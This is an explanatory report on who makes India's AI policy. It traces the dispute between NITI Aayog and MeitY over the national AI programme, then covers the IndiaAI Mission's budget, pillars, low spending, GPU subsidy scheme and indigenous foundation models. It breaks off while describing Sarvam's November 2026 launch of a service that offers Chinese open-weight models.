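# NITI Aayog, MeitY and the IndiaAI Mission: who makes India's AI policy

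## What NITI Aayog and MeitY each have the power to do

Two bodies have led the Indian government's work on artificial intelligence (AI). NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the government's policy think tank, and the Prime Minister chairs it. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for computing, electronics and the internet, and administers the country's information technology law. In the February 2018 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the job of setting up a national AI programme. MeitY runs India's current programme, the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is 10 million).

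AI policy covers at least three powers, and a body can hold one without the others. The common description of those years, in which AI policy moved from the think tank to the ministry, doesn't separate them. Writing a strategy means setting out what the government should want from AI and which sectors should come first. Any body the Prime Minister asks can write one, and nobody has to follow it. Running a programme means spending money that Parliament has voted and answering for the results. Making rules means binding companies and citizens, which a ministry can do only under an Act of Parliament.

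### NITI Aayog: a mandate to advise

The Cabinet Secretariat (2015) issued a resolution on 1 January 2015 that created NITI Aayog and abolished the Planning Commission, which had drawn up India's five-year plans since 1950. Neither body ever had a basis in statute or the Constitution. The Cabinet can therefore widen, narrow or abolish NITI Aayog's role by another resolution, and NITI Aayog cannot impose a duty on a private company.

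The resolution aims to separate the "process" of governance from its "strategy", and it puts NITI Aayog on the strategy side. Three of NITI Aayog's thirteen objectives bear on AI. Paragraph 12(f) gives it the job of designing long-term policies, programmes and "initiatives", and of checking how well they are going. That plainly covers writing a national AI strategy. It may also cover running the initiatives NITI Aayog designs, but the wording leaves this open. Paragraph 12(k) adds monitoring and evaluating programmes in general, including identifying the resources they need, but gives NITI Aayog no means of supplying those resources.

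Under paragraph 12(i), NITI Aayog is to "offer a platform for resolution of inter-sectoral and inter-departmental issues". It can bring disagreeing ministries together, but it cannot settle their dispute. If they still disagree, the Cabinet decides, under separate rules in which the Government of India (1961) set out how departments handle their business and consult one another. The platform is also not much use when NITI Aayog is itself a party to the dispute.

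NITI Aayog still has influence in practice. The Prime Minister appoints its vice-chairperson and chief executive, and can nominate up to four Union ministers as members. Arun Jaitley, then the finance minister, was among the first. Its Governing Council includes the chief ministers, who head the state governments. NITI Aayog's advice can carry considerable weight when the Prime Minister is interested in the subject, but it has no legal force.

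NITI Aayog lacks its predecessor's control over money. The Planning Commission prepared the five-year and annual plans and decided how much each state and central ministry received under them. It then reviewed progress, and a government that had fallen behind or diverted funds could not count on the next instalment. In *Confusion persists on NITI Aayog's role*, written around the new body's first anniversary, Deepak Razdan remarked that the old commission "wielded a stick". Razdan expected NITI Aayog to end up as a hub for academic reports, with the states left to bargain for funds one ministry at a time.

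The Indian Economic Service's *NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India)*, by three government economists, also describes the new body as the Planning Commission "with expanded scope but without its financial powers", because influence over the yearly allocations had gone to the finance ministry. It records one partial exception, a new ₹20,000 crore line for "Special Assistance" in the 2015–16 budget. The finance ministry told a parliamentary committee that it would pay this out on NITI Aayog's recommendation, an idea the committee disliked.

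The Ministry of Planning answers to Parliament on NITI Aayog's behalf. This is the ministry's only duty in the official list of government business, as reproduced in NITI Aayog's *Self-Appraisal Form under Section 4(1)(b) of RTI Act, 2005*.

### MeitY: subjects, a budget and an Act

MeitY is a line ministry, which means it holds a programme's budget, carries the programme out and answers to Parliament for it. It became a separate ministry in 2016. Before that, it was a department of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, according to Mohan's short history for the research institute IMPRI.

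MeitY's authority inside the government comes from the Cabinet Secretariat's *The Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961*. The President makes these rules under Article 77(3) of the Constitution, and they divide the government's work among its departments by subject. MeitY's subjects include policy on information technology, electronics and the internet (except licensing internet providers), the promotion of the software and hardware industries, semiconductor manufacturing, cyber laws and the administration of the Information Technology Act 2000.

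AI is not on the list, at least in the rules as they stood on 27 September 2024, more than six months after the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. NITI Aayog's own entry doesn't mention AI either, and repeats the objectives of the 2015 resolution almost word for word. The government can add specific tasks to that entry, as it did in January 2017, when it gave NITI Aayog the job of monitoring two spending plans, one for Scheduled Castes and one for tribal communities. It added nothing comparable for AI after the 2018 budget speech.

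MeitY can act on AI without a special entry in the Allocation of Business Rules, because "policy matters relating to information technology" covers AI on any ordinary reading. Still, its authority over a subject is harder to contest when the rules name that subject. The President added online gaming to MeitY's list in December 2022, and when the government later brought a bill against online money games, the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, could cite the rules to explain why MeitY was the ministry legislating. For AI, MeitY has to argue from the general heading, and another body can reply that AI in hospitals is a health matter, or that a technology affecting every sector needs a coordinator above the ministries.

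The government can formally move a subject between ministries with a short amendment to the rules. MeitY's list of subjects used to contain the promotion of digital transactions "including" digital payments. In July 2023, the Cabinet Secretariat's Three Hundred and Seventy-first Amendment (2023) changed "including" to "excluding" and gave digital payments to the finance ministry. The rules as of September 2024 record no such transfer of AI from NITI Aayog to MeitY. Any AI responsibilities that moved between them did so through Cabinet decisions and budgets.

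MeitY has its own demand for grants, the request for funds that each ministry puts to Parliament every year. The National Portal of India carries these demands from 2010 onwards, along with the funds the ministry has released under each scheme. MeitY also takes questions in Parliament about AI regulation. The Rajya Sabha's *Amendment in IT Act to Regulate AI* (2024) records that in August 2024 Mahua Maji, a member of the upper house, asked MeitY's minister whether the government had a timeline for new rules on AI.

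The clearest difference between the two bodies' powers comes from the Information Technology Act. The Act lets the central government make binding rules, which MeitY drafts and issues because it administers the Act. On 10 February 2026, MeitY issued amended rules covering AI-generated material. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026), "intermediaries" already had duties over unlawful content, and the amended rules extended those duties to AI-generated material. An intermediary is, roughly, a company that carries or hosts what other people post, such as a social media platform.

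The penalty for breaching these duties is indirect. Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for their users' content, and a company that breaks the rules loses that protection. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a chatbot service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). MeitY therefore has real but somewhat accidental power over AI companies, since that power comes from a law that Parliament wrote in 2000 with other businesses in mind.

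The Act also creates criminal offences, including identity theft and cyber terrorism, but MeitY has no police force to enforce them. Policing is a state subject under the Constitution, as a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025) pointed out. Like NITI Aayog, MeitY also issues plenty of guidance that is not law. In August 2026 an official told the Hindustan Times that the ministry might introduce a rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories and guidelines or risk legal action (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). MeitY can propose such a rule because, unlike NITI Aayog, it has an Act under which to make it.

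### How a programme gets its money

A national programme usually goes through six steps between the initial idea and the first spending. A body can have a lot of power over one step and no role in the next.

A large programme often begins when the finance minister announces it in the budget speech, around 1 February. The minister may also say who will lead it. The announcement has political weight but authorises no spending. Someone then has to write a proposal that sets out the programme's aims, annual costs, staffing and the body that will carry it out. Other ministries comment on the draft, and those that think the subject is theirs tend to say so then.

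A large proposal next goes to the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee (EFC), headed by the expenditure secretary. The EFC checks whether the costs are credible, whether an existing scheme already does the same work and whether the sponsor can manage the programme. It can recommend the plan, ask for a smaller one or send it back. It does not make the final decision, but a sponsor who cannot satisfy the finance ministry will have a weak case to take to the Cabinet.

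After the appraisal, the sponsor circulates a Cabinet note, the formal paper on which the Cabinet decides. If the Cabinet approves the programme, it sets an outlay, the total for the programme's whole life, but this does not release any money. Each year the finance minister has to include a sum for the programme in the budget, the lower house has to vote the demand for grants that contains it, and Parliament has to pass an Appropriation Act to release it. That sum can be much smaller than a proportionate share of the outlay, and the ministry may not manage to spend all of it.

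Early in this sequence, NITI Aayog can suggest the line in the budget speech, design the programme and write the proposal, and nothing prevents it from sponsoring a Cabinet note. From the EFC onwards, the questions are about who will hold the money and hire the people. A line ministry has a practical advantage here because it already has a budget, a staff and a record of running schemes, but NITI Aayog's own history suggests that this is not a legal advantage.

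### The Atal Innovation Mission

NITI Aayog is a think tank, but it can also run programmes, as it does with the Atal Innovation Mission. The mission pays for school workshops where pupils build things with electronics and 3D printers, and for incubators that house new companies. The finance minister announced it in the 2015–16 budget. NITI Aayog set up an expert committee to work out how to start the mission, then ran it itself instead of passing the plan to a ministry. *Objectives and Features*, NITI Aayog's description of itself, still lists the mission as its flagship initiative. In November 2024 the Cabinet approved ₹2,750 crore to continue the mission under NITI Aayog until March 2028.

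This is consistent with the lack of financial powers that Razdan and the government economists described, because they were writing about the power to allocate funds to others, above all to the states. The 2015 resolution leaves room for NITI Aayog to spend its own budget on its own programme. Paragraph 12(h) provides for a support system for innovation and entrepreneurs, and 12(m) allows "other activities as may be necessary" to further the national development agenda. An AI programme would have fitted under those words about as well as school workshops do. Custom and administrative convenience supported MeitY's argument that a ministry should run the AI programme, but no rule disqualified NITI Aayog.

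In March 2015 NITI Aayog inherited a very large operating body from the Planning Commission, the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues Aadhaar identity numbers. Less than six months later, on 12 September 2015, the President moved that body to the department that is now MeitY, according to the footnotes to the Cabinet Secretariat's allocation rules. So the government had already tried leaving a big digital operation with its think tank, and decided against it, more than two years before anyone asked NITI Aayog to set up an AI programme.

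The Atal Innovation Mission offers grants to schools and incubators, but this gives NITI Aayog no authority over those that refuse the money. NITI Aayog could make binding rules on AI only if Parliament passed a new law putting it in charge, or if the President transferred responsibility for the Information Technology Act to it from MeitY.

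## How MeitY won control of the national AI programme

### Two tracks in 2018

The commerce ministry was the first to propose a national AI programme. It set up a task force on AI and the economy in August 2017. In January 2018 the task force recommended a mission drawn from several ministries to coordinate the government's AI work, according to an official statement reposted by TaxTMI (2018). Less than two weeks later Arun Jaitley, the finance minister, gave the subject to NITI Aayog. In his budget speech he told it to establish a national programme to guide research and development in new technologies, according to NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.

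The Committee of Secretaries, a group of the government's most senior civil servants, met on 8 February, a week after the speech. Jaitley had asked for a programme, but the committee asked NITI Aayog only to formulate a "National Strategy Plan for AI" in consultation with ministries, academics and companies (SCC Online's *Finalisation of national artificial intelligence mission* (2018) gives the official wording). Neither instruction settled who would hold the budget, which was what most of the later dispute was about.

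MeitY began its own work at about the same time. Soon after the budget, an official told Zee Business (*IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence*) that the ministry had formed four committees on AI. Their members included directors of the Indian Institutes of Technology, company representatives and officials of Nasscom, the software industry's trade body. By July, the government had issued a statement saying that NITI Aayog was writing the national strategy and MeitY was creating "a policy framework". The statement did not explain how the two would fit together.

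NITI Aayog published its strategy on 4 June 2018 as a discussion paper. It chose five sectors where AI could meet social needs: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It proposed Centres of Research Excellence (CORE) to do fundamental research, and International Centres of Transformational AI (ICTAI) to develop and deploy applications with private companies as partners. It also called for shared computing facilities and a national marketplace for data and AI models.

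The strategy had no budget. Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that NITI Aayog had "consciously avoided" specifics such as execution and cost, because the recommendations needed wider consultation first. That was reasonable for a discussion paper, but it left open who would build the centres. As well as writing policy, NITI Aayog had already joined with technology companies on trial projects in farming and health.

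### What MeitY's committees recommended

The four committees divided the subject by theme. Committee A, on platforms and data, recommended an open National Artificial Intelligence Resource Platform, a central hub where researchers could find data, tools and literature in a common format (Chronicle India's *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*). Committee B looked for national missions in fields ranging from agriculture and water to law and finance. It wanted ministries to put their data on common platforms and proposed "grand challenges" to draw in the public (Chronicle India's *Committee on Leveraging AI for identifying National Missions in Key Sectors*). Committee D dealt with security, law and ethics. Its main proposals were AI tools for cyber defence, research into the weaknesses of AI applications, contests to find teams worth funding, and infrastructure for anonymising data (Chronicle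 India's *Committee on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues*).

Committee C covered skills, research and policy, and also considered who should be in charge. Its chairman was R. Chandrashekhar, a former MeitY secretary who had gone on to lead Nasscom. In MeitY's *Report of Committee* (July 2019), the committee recommended a National Council on AI with members from government, universities and industry. Because AI cuts across ministries, it thought NITI Aayog might be the right body to set up the council and pass its advice to line ministries.

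The council's members would meet only from time to time, so the committee also wanted a permanent secretariat, "housed in and tethered to Meity". This secretariat would draw up and drive the national strategy, coordinate the ministries, and act as a think tank on questions such as which sectors to target. The Committee of Secretaries had given NITI Aayog similar tasks. Under this plan, NITI Aayog would have convened the council while staff attached to MeitY did most of the work. Chandrashekhar's committee was an advisory group with several outside members, so its plan was not necessarily the ministry's position. Still, it shows that people close to MeitY saw a use for NITI Aayog's standing above the ministries.

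The committee also urged restraint in spending. It wanted a "bias towards implementation", meaning adapting available technology and testing it in real settings, and it warned that government research funds were small compared with what foreign companies and governments were spending. It recommended several centres of excellence, run with industry and universities and at least partly funded by the government. Its caution about spending may help explain why MeitY asked for so much less money than NITI Aayog did.

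MeitY eventually released all four reports, as SCC Online's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has released 4 Artificial Intelligence Committees* records, but it had not yet done so in the autumn of 2019, when the finance ministry was weighing the two bodies' proposals. At that point, outsiders could read only NITI Aayog's thinking.

### The rival proposals of 2019

In May 2019, NITI Aayog circulated a Cabinet note asking for ₹7,500 crore over three years to carry out its AI strategy. The money would pay for five CORE and 20 ICTAI centres, and for AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform for AI that anyone could use. NITI Aayog was asking to supervise the programme as well as design it. One of its members would head a task force of representatives from all the ministries and states to oversee the work, according to Swarajya's summary of the note.

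MeitY sent the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee (EFC) a separate and much smaller proposal. Most press reports put its cost at ₹400 crore, but Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog’s Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan*, which drew on the newspaper Business Standard, gave MeitY's estimate as ₹470–480 crore.

| | NITI Aayog | MeitY |
|---|---|---|
| Request | ₹7,500 crore over three years | ₹400 crore (₹470–480 crore in one account) |
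| Centres | Five CORE for fundamental research, 20 ICTAI for applications | One national AI centre |
| Shared infrastructure | AIRAWAT cloud computing platform | National AI portal |
| Applications | Developed through the ICTAI | Trial projects in health and education |
| Progress by October 2019 | EFC had cleared ₹7,000 crore | Proposal with the EFC |

The EFC asked NITI Aayog and MeitY why their estimates were so far apart. Much of the gap arose because they planned to buy different things. MeitY wanted a web portal and some trial projects, which cost little, whereas NITI Aayog wanted research institutes and a supercomputer, which are expensive to build and run.

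By September 2019 the EFC had approved ₹7,000 crore until 2024–25, an official told Business Standard. The total was only 7% below NITI Aayog's request, but it had to cover a longer period. If spending had begun in 2020–21, it would have averaged about ₹1,400 crore a year, compared with the ₹2,500 crore a year NITI Aayog had wanted.

The same official expected NITI Aayog to be the line ministry for the programme and the Cabinet to approve it soon, according to Analytics India Magazine's *NITI Aayog To Get ₹7,000 Crore To Execute AI Project*. That would have given a think tank the budget for India's AI programme, so the finance ministry's committee evidently didn't think NITI Aayog's status should prevent it from spending the money.

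### Overlap or monopoly

Before the Cabinet could decide, MeitY officials complained at a meeting of ministries in August 2019 that NITI Aayog's plan overlapped with their ministry's own work in many places. They also asked the finance ministry to step in, as Inc42 reported in *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission*. MeitY had opposed NITI Aayog's role in AI several times before.

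In reply, a senior NITI Aayog official told the Economic Times that AI could not be the monopoly of a single ministry. The official said every department should adopt it, as long as they did not duplicate one another's work (Electronics B2B reported the exchange).

MeitY had a point about the centres, because its planned national AI centre and the centres of excellence that Chandrashekhar's committee had just recommended would have done much the same work as the CORE and ICTAI. The data hub that Committee A wanted also resembled NITI Aayog's proposed marketplace. But nothing in MeitY's ₹400 crore proposal would have supplied computing power on the scale of AIRAWAT.

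NITI Aayog's reply didn't really answer the complaint. Hospitals and farm agencies can use AI whichever body runs the national programme, but somebody has to hold the ₹7,000 crore and answer for it. NITI Aayog's plan would have given one of its members the leading role. Its better argument was its mandate from the budget speech, though MeitY could reply that it was already responsible for information technology.

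Another NITI Aayog official denied that there was any dispute, telling the Economic Times, "We work together to take India forward." *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019) repeated the remark. The official was responding to the government's decision to appoint a committee to resolve the two bodies' differences, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

### The VijayRaghavan committee

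The government formed the committee in October 2019, and GKToday reported on it on 23 October in *K Vijay Raghavan committee to resolve MeitY and NITI fight* (2019). K. VijayRaghavan, a biologist and the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, chaired it. The other three members were NITI Aayog's chief executive and the top civil servants of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology. The committee had to find where government bodies were duplicating one another's work on AI and say which should do what. Such disputes usually went to NITI Aayog, but it was a party to this one.

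VijayRaghavan was already due to lead a task force to identify AI projects when the EFC clearance became public, according to *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* (Roychoudhury and Alawadhi). NITI Aayog's Cabinet note had proposed that one of its own members head the task force overseeing the programme. If these were the same task force, NITI Aayog had won the funding but lost control of the programme's leadership.

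The Department of Science and Technology had its own interest because it was running a research mission on "cyber-physical systems", which combine software with machines and sensors. Rao Inderjit Singh, the planning minister, told the lower house of Parliament that the AI part of this mission would follow NITI Aayog's recommendations. He also said the government would soon decide how to carry out the whole national strategy, according to India Business and Trade's *National strategy for AI in the pipeline*.

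Under a settlement reached about a year after the panel began work, MeitY would implement the programme and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. The fullest account is Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*, a reprint of an Economic Times story. The reprint is undated, but its contents place it in the last three months of 2020. It says VijayRaghavan's committee was formed the previous year and quotes a minister's recent speech at the government's AI summit, which opened on 5 October 2020, according to Embassy of India, Cairo's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (2020). MeitY and NITI Aayog organised the summit together, so they could still cooperate in public.

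The evidence for the decision is fairly thin. The Economic Times relied on unnamed officials, and Inc42's *India’s AI Mission Gets Go-Ahead* credited the same newspaper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The officials did not say whether VijayRaghavan's panel had made the choice or only advised someone higher up, or why MeitY had won. MeitY did later take the IndiaAI Mission forward, which supports the story.

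One NITI Aayog official explained the outcome by saying that NITI Aayog had produced the strategy and a way of implementing it, but did not run programmes "barring a few like AIM", the Atal Innovation Mission. Yet a year earlier, NITI Aayog had been preparing to run a ₹7,000 crore programme with the EFC's approval. The explanation therefore sounds more like acceptance after the fact than a rule that had settled the matter in advance.

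The decision gave MeitY the right to run the programme, but the Cabinet had not approved NITI Aayog's plan, and MeitY began drafting a new proposal. An official said that its budget would be "close" to NITI Aayog's figure, and that the ministry would keep some elements of the earlier plan and add new ones. It would also bring the government's existing centres of excellence in AI and related fields under the programme. MeitY had therefore dropped its own ₹400 crore plan in favour of a programme on roughly the scale it had objected to.

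The official also promised a Cabinet note soon. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission more than three years later, in March 2024, with an outlay about 50% larger than the sum the EFC had cleared for NITI Aayog.

### What became of AIRAWAT

NITI Aayog kept developing AIRAWAT while VijayRaghavan's panel worked. In January 2020 it published a detailed plan, *AIRAWAT*, which argued that India's existing supercomputers could not meet the need for AI computing. They were designed for tasks such as weather modelling and were running at full capacity, and start-ups had little access to them. India then had two machines among the world's 500 fastest, ranked 57th and 100th.

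NITI Aayog compared several ways of providing the computing power and recommended one large central facility, open to researchers, students and start-ups across India. Small facilities scattered around the country would duplicate building and staff costs and suit only small projects. Renting from commercial cloud companies raised concerns about data sharing and unpredictable bills.

In its AIRAWAT plan, NITI Aayog sought less control than in the 2019 Cabinet note and left room for other bodies to build the project. An inter-ministerial task force would lead the work, but a NITI Aayog member would not have to head it. The project could be funded by topping up the National Supercomputing Mission, which MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology ran jointly. Anna Roy, the senior adviser who introduced the paper, described the approach as "facilitation of innovation, rather than implementation".

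MeitY did build a version of it, funding a machine called AIRAWAT as a proof of concept. The ministry's research organisation, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, installed it in Pune and linked it to an earlier supercomputer there. The combined system ranked 75th in the world in the TOP500 list of mid-2023, sustaining about 8.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Summit, the American machine that NITI Aayog had cited as a model in 2020, had sustained more than 148 petaflops.

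## What the IndiaAI Mission pays for and what it has delivered

### From working groups to Cabinet approval

In October 2023, seven expert working groups gave MeitY a report, *IndiaAI 2023*, on what a national programme should contain. Their proposals included shared computing power, a platform for public data and training in AI skills. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024, included all three.

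The Cabinet gave the job of running the Mission to the "IndiaAI" Independent Business Division of Digital India Corporation, according to an announcement on PMINDIA, the Prime Minister's website. Digital India Corporation is a company under MeitY, so the ministry remains responsible for the Mission while the division runs it day to day. Sudeep Shrivastava was the Mission's chief operating officer in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

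### Seven pillars

The Mission has seven parts, which the government calls pillars. The figures below come from *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the parliamentary committee that oversees MeitY. The targets come from the committee's review of the ministry's budget, *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train and run most AI models.

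| Component | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44% | At least 10,000 GPUs, and an online marketplace for AI services |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19% | 15–20 Indian AI models |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 19% | Funding for 1,050 start-ups |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 9% | Support for 13,500 students, and 570 teaching labs |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 7% | 25 projects on problems that public bodies put forward |
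| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 2% | One platform for public data, and data units in 50 ministries and departments |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | An AI Safety Institute, with tools and checklists for developers |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1% | |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% | |

The first two pillars take 63% of the money, so the Mission is mainly a plan to build Indian AI models and supply the chips they need. The start-up money would come to about ₹1.85 crore per company if MeitY reached its target, which would help a young firm but is far too little to train a large model. Safe and Trusted AI gets about ₹4 crore a year, a fifth of the Mission's overheads budget. That can pay for research projects and guidance, but not for a sizeable regulator.

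Much of this had already appeared in NITI Aayog's papers. AIRAWAT was meant to provide shared computing. The 2018 strategy's national marketplace for data and models has become the datasets platform and the AI marketplace, and the applications initiative does some of what NITI Aayog intended its ICTAI centres to do. The Innovation Centre resembles the proposed CORE institutes less closely, because it backs teams that build large models, while NITI Aayog wanted fundamental research. Start-up finance and student support, which together make up more than a quarter of the outlay, were not among the main items in press accounts of NITI Aayog's ₹7,500 crore proposal.

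MeitY still uses the 2018 strategy. When the parliamentary committee asked which sectors AI would affect most, the ministry listed the strategy's five sectors first. The Mission's first innovation challenge, in August 2024, covered 13 problems in five slightly different areas: agriculture, health care, governance, help for people with learning disabilities, and climate change and disasters.

### Outlay, budget and spending

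The Mission has so far spent very little of its outlay. Its funding for each financial year, which starts in April, begins as a budget estimate. Later in the year, the finance ministry replaces this with a revised estimate that reflects how fast the Mission is spending. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published all of these figures in March 2026.

| ₹ crore | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
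|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Budget estimate | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised estimate | 173 | 800 | – |
| Actual spending | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) | – |

By the end of December 2025, almost 22 months after the Cabinet's approval, the Mission had spent about ₹276 crore, or 2.7% of its outlay. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, written for PRS Legislative Research, wrote that the Mission had used less than 50% of its funds since its launch. That figure is generous because Menon counted the whole revised estimate for 2025–26 as spent. In the first nine months of that year, the Mission spent 13% of its original annual budget.

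The parliamentary committee, chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, asked MeitY to explain the low spending. It also said the ministry's failure to persuade the finance ministry to provide the money it wanted was "a matter of concern". But the low spending largely explains the finance ministry's reluctance. Business Standard (2026) gave it as the reason the finance ministry halved the Mission's budget for 2026–27. The new budget is still 25% above the revised estimate for the year before, so the Mission can grow if it spends the money.

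MeitY replied that the Mission was only in its second year. It said it had used the first phase to set up the institution, consult interested parties and write guidelines, and that work had "accelerated in recent months". That is a fair explanation for 2024–25, when MeitY was starting from almost nothing, but it is less convincing for 2025–26, because the ministry had asked for ₹2,000 crore that year knowing how far the preparations had got.

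The ministry's targets for 2025–26 were also modest. It planned to support 1,000 students, set up 120 labs and help 100 start-ups, against five-year targets of 13,500 students, 570 labs and 1,050 start-ups. It told the committee that it had already met many of that year's targets, but meeting all of them would still have left most of the five-year work for later. FutureSkills has more time because the Cabinet allowed eight years of funding for that pillar.

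If the Mission spent all of its revised estimate for 2025–26 and all of its budget for 2026–27, it would have used about ₹1,820 crore in three years. To use up the outlay, it would then have to spend about ₹4,280 crore in each of the remaining two years, more than four times its current budget. Unless the government extends the Mission, it will probably spend well below the full outlay.

The Cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase of the IndiaAI Mission as of early December 2026. In July, it approved a second phase of the government's semiconductor programme, with an outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore (a lakh is 100,000), according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about 12 times the IndiaAI outlay, but it does not add to the Mission's budget.

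It is harder to tell which pillars are behind, because in February 2026 MeitY gave the Rajya Sabha the outlay for each pillar but not the spending, according to the website veda.ng.

### How the Mission gets its computing power

The Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs by December 2025, according to Menon, against a target of 10,000. It could exceed the target while spending so little because private companies buy the chips and the Mission subsidises their use.

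Cloud companies bid to supply computing time at an hourly price per GPU. After three rounds of bidding, the government let companies add GPUs at any time, provided they charged the average of the lowest bids, nearly ₹115 an hour per GPU. Researchers, start-ups and others apply with a project and, if the Mission approves it, get a set number of hours at a subsidised rate. The GPUs the government describes as "onboarded" are therefore chips that companies have offered at the agreed price.

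That also helps explain a complaint from the parliamentary committee. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reported that members were worried about delays in procuring the promised 10,000 GPUs. The official count had passed 38,000 three months earlier. Offering GPUs costs the government little until somebody uses them, so the count can be high while spending is very low.

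NITI Aayog had earlier worried about unpredictable bills and data sharing when renting from cloud companies. A fixed hourly price addresses the billing concern but not the one about data sharing. Renting also let MeitY offer large numbers of GPUs without first building a national facility, which would have been slow and left the government with chips that soon go out of date.

In August 2026, Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, told the lower house that the Mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours. He also said that 15 companies were on the panel of suppliers, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

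At ₹115 each, those hours would cost about ₹107 crore, or 2.3% of the outlay for computing. The government's bill should be lower, because users pay part of the price and may not use every hour allocated to them. But Prasada listed the projects separately from the 20 AI models that the Mission supports, so the total may leave out the GPUs that went to model developers, who are likely to be the heaviest users. The ₹107 crore is therefore a rough value for one group of awards, not total spending on computing.

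The same hours would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for only about ten days. Even if the model developers used several times as many hours, companies offering GPUs through the Mission would have good reason to worry about idle chips. In October 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the government would guarantee usage for up to five years, in phases, so that bidders could be sure of the commercial value of their GPUs. This moves some of the risk from the companies to the government, because the Mission could pay for computing time that nobody needs if demand stays low.

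At the full price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, the whole computing outlay would pay for 38,000 GPUs running around the clock for about 14 months, so the government couldn't afford to guarantee payment for all of them.

MeitY nevertheless requested proposals for another 10,000 GPUs in October 2026. The government would use 3,000 itself and open 7,000 to bids from companies. Business Standard reported a government estimate that this would bring the national total above 50,000. The published counts are hard to reconcile. The newspaper gave the Mission's total as more than 38,000, the figure already reached in December 2025, but also said that nearly 15,000 GPUs had been added in January 2026. Adding both to the new request would give about 63,000.

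The government is also starting to buy its own machines, which is closer to what NITI Aayog recommended. It has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 million trillion calculations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi. Its rated speed is about 130 times that of the Pune machine named AIRAWAT, but suppliers usually rate AI systems on less precise arithmetic than the TOP500 list uses, so the real gap is probably much smaller.

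### Models and applications

By August 2026, the Mission had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that others can adapt. Twelve were for large models that handle several kinds of material, such as text, speech and images, and eight were for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. The Mission's target was to develop 15–20 models. The number of proposals selected is at the top of that range, but selection is only the first step in developing a model.

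Several teams had already launched models. Sarvam AI, a start-up, had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger one exceeds the Mission's goal of 100 billion. Gnani.AI had launched a model that turns speech directly into speech, BharatGen a set of multilingual models, and Avataar AI a video generator.

Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams selected, followed on 26 November 2026 with a language model and a text-to-speech model, both trained from scratch in India. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) described the research behind them, part of which deals with how Indian-language text is split into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Tokenisers designed mainly around English tend to cut Indian scripts into many small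 pieces, so each sentence takes more computing to process.

Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that a model can learn from similarities between languages written in different scripts. Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser. Chariot also reported that performance on Indian languages improved by 5–8% for the same computing power, with no loss in English or computer code. The method is open source, so other Indian developers can use it even if few people adopt Chariot's own models.

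A second method trains three sizes of model together, for use on anything from a data centre to a phone. Chariot reported that this improved training speed by 62% over training them separately, which matters to teams with a limited allocation of GPUs.

The applications pillar has run 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, which led to 62 prototypes, and public bodies have put 20 AI solutions into use. That looks close to the five-year target of 25 applied projects, although a "solution" may be much smaller than a project. The government has also approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and union territories, and 22 of them have started work.

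These figures count things launched or approved and are a poor measure of how many people use them. The harder test for the models is whether Indian companies and government departments choose them over foreign ones.

### Sarvam and the Chinese models

That question became a public dispute in November 2026, when Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that gives customers a single connection to several AI models running on computers in India. It offers Sarvam's own model alongside models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

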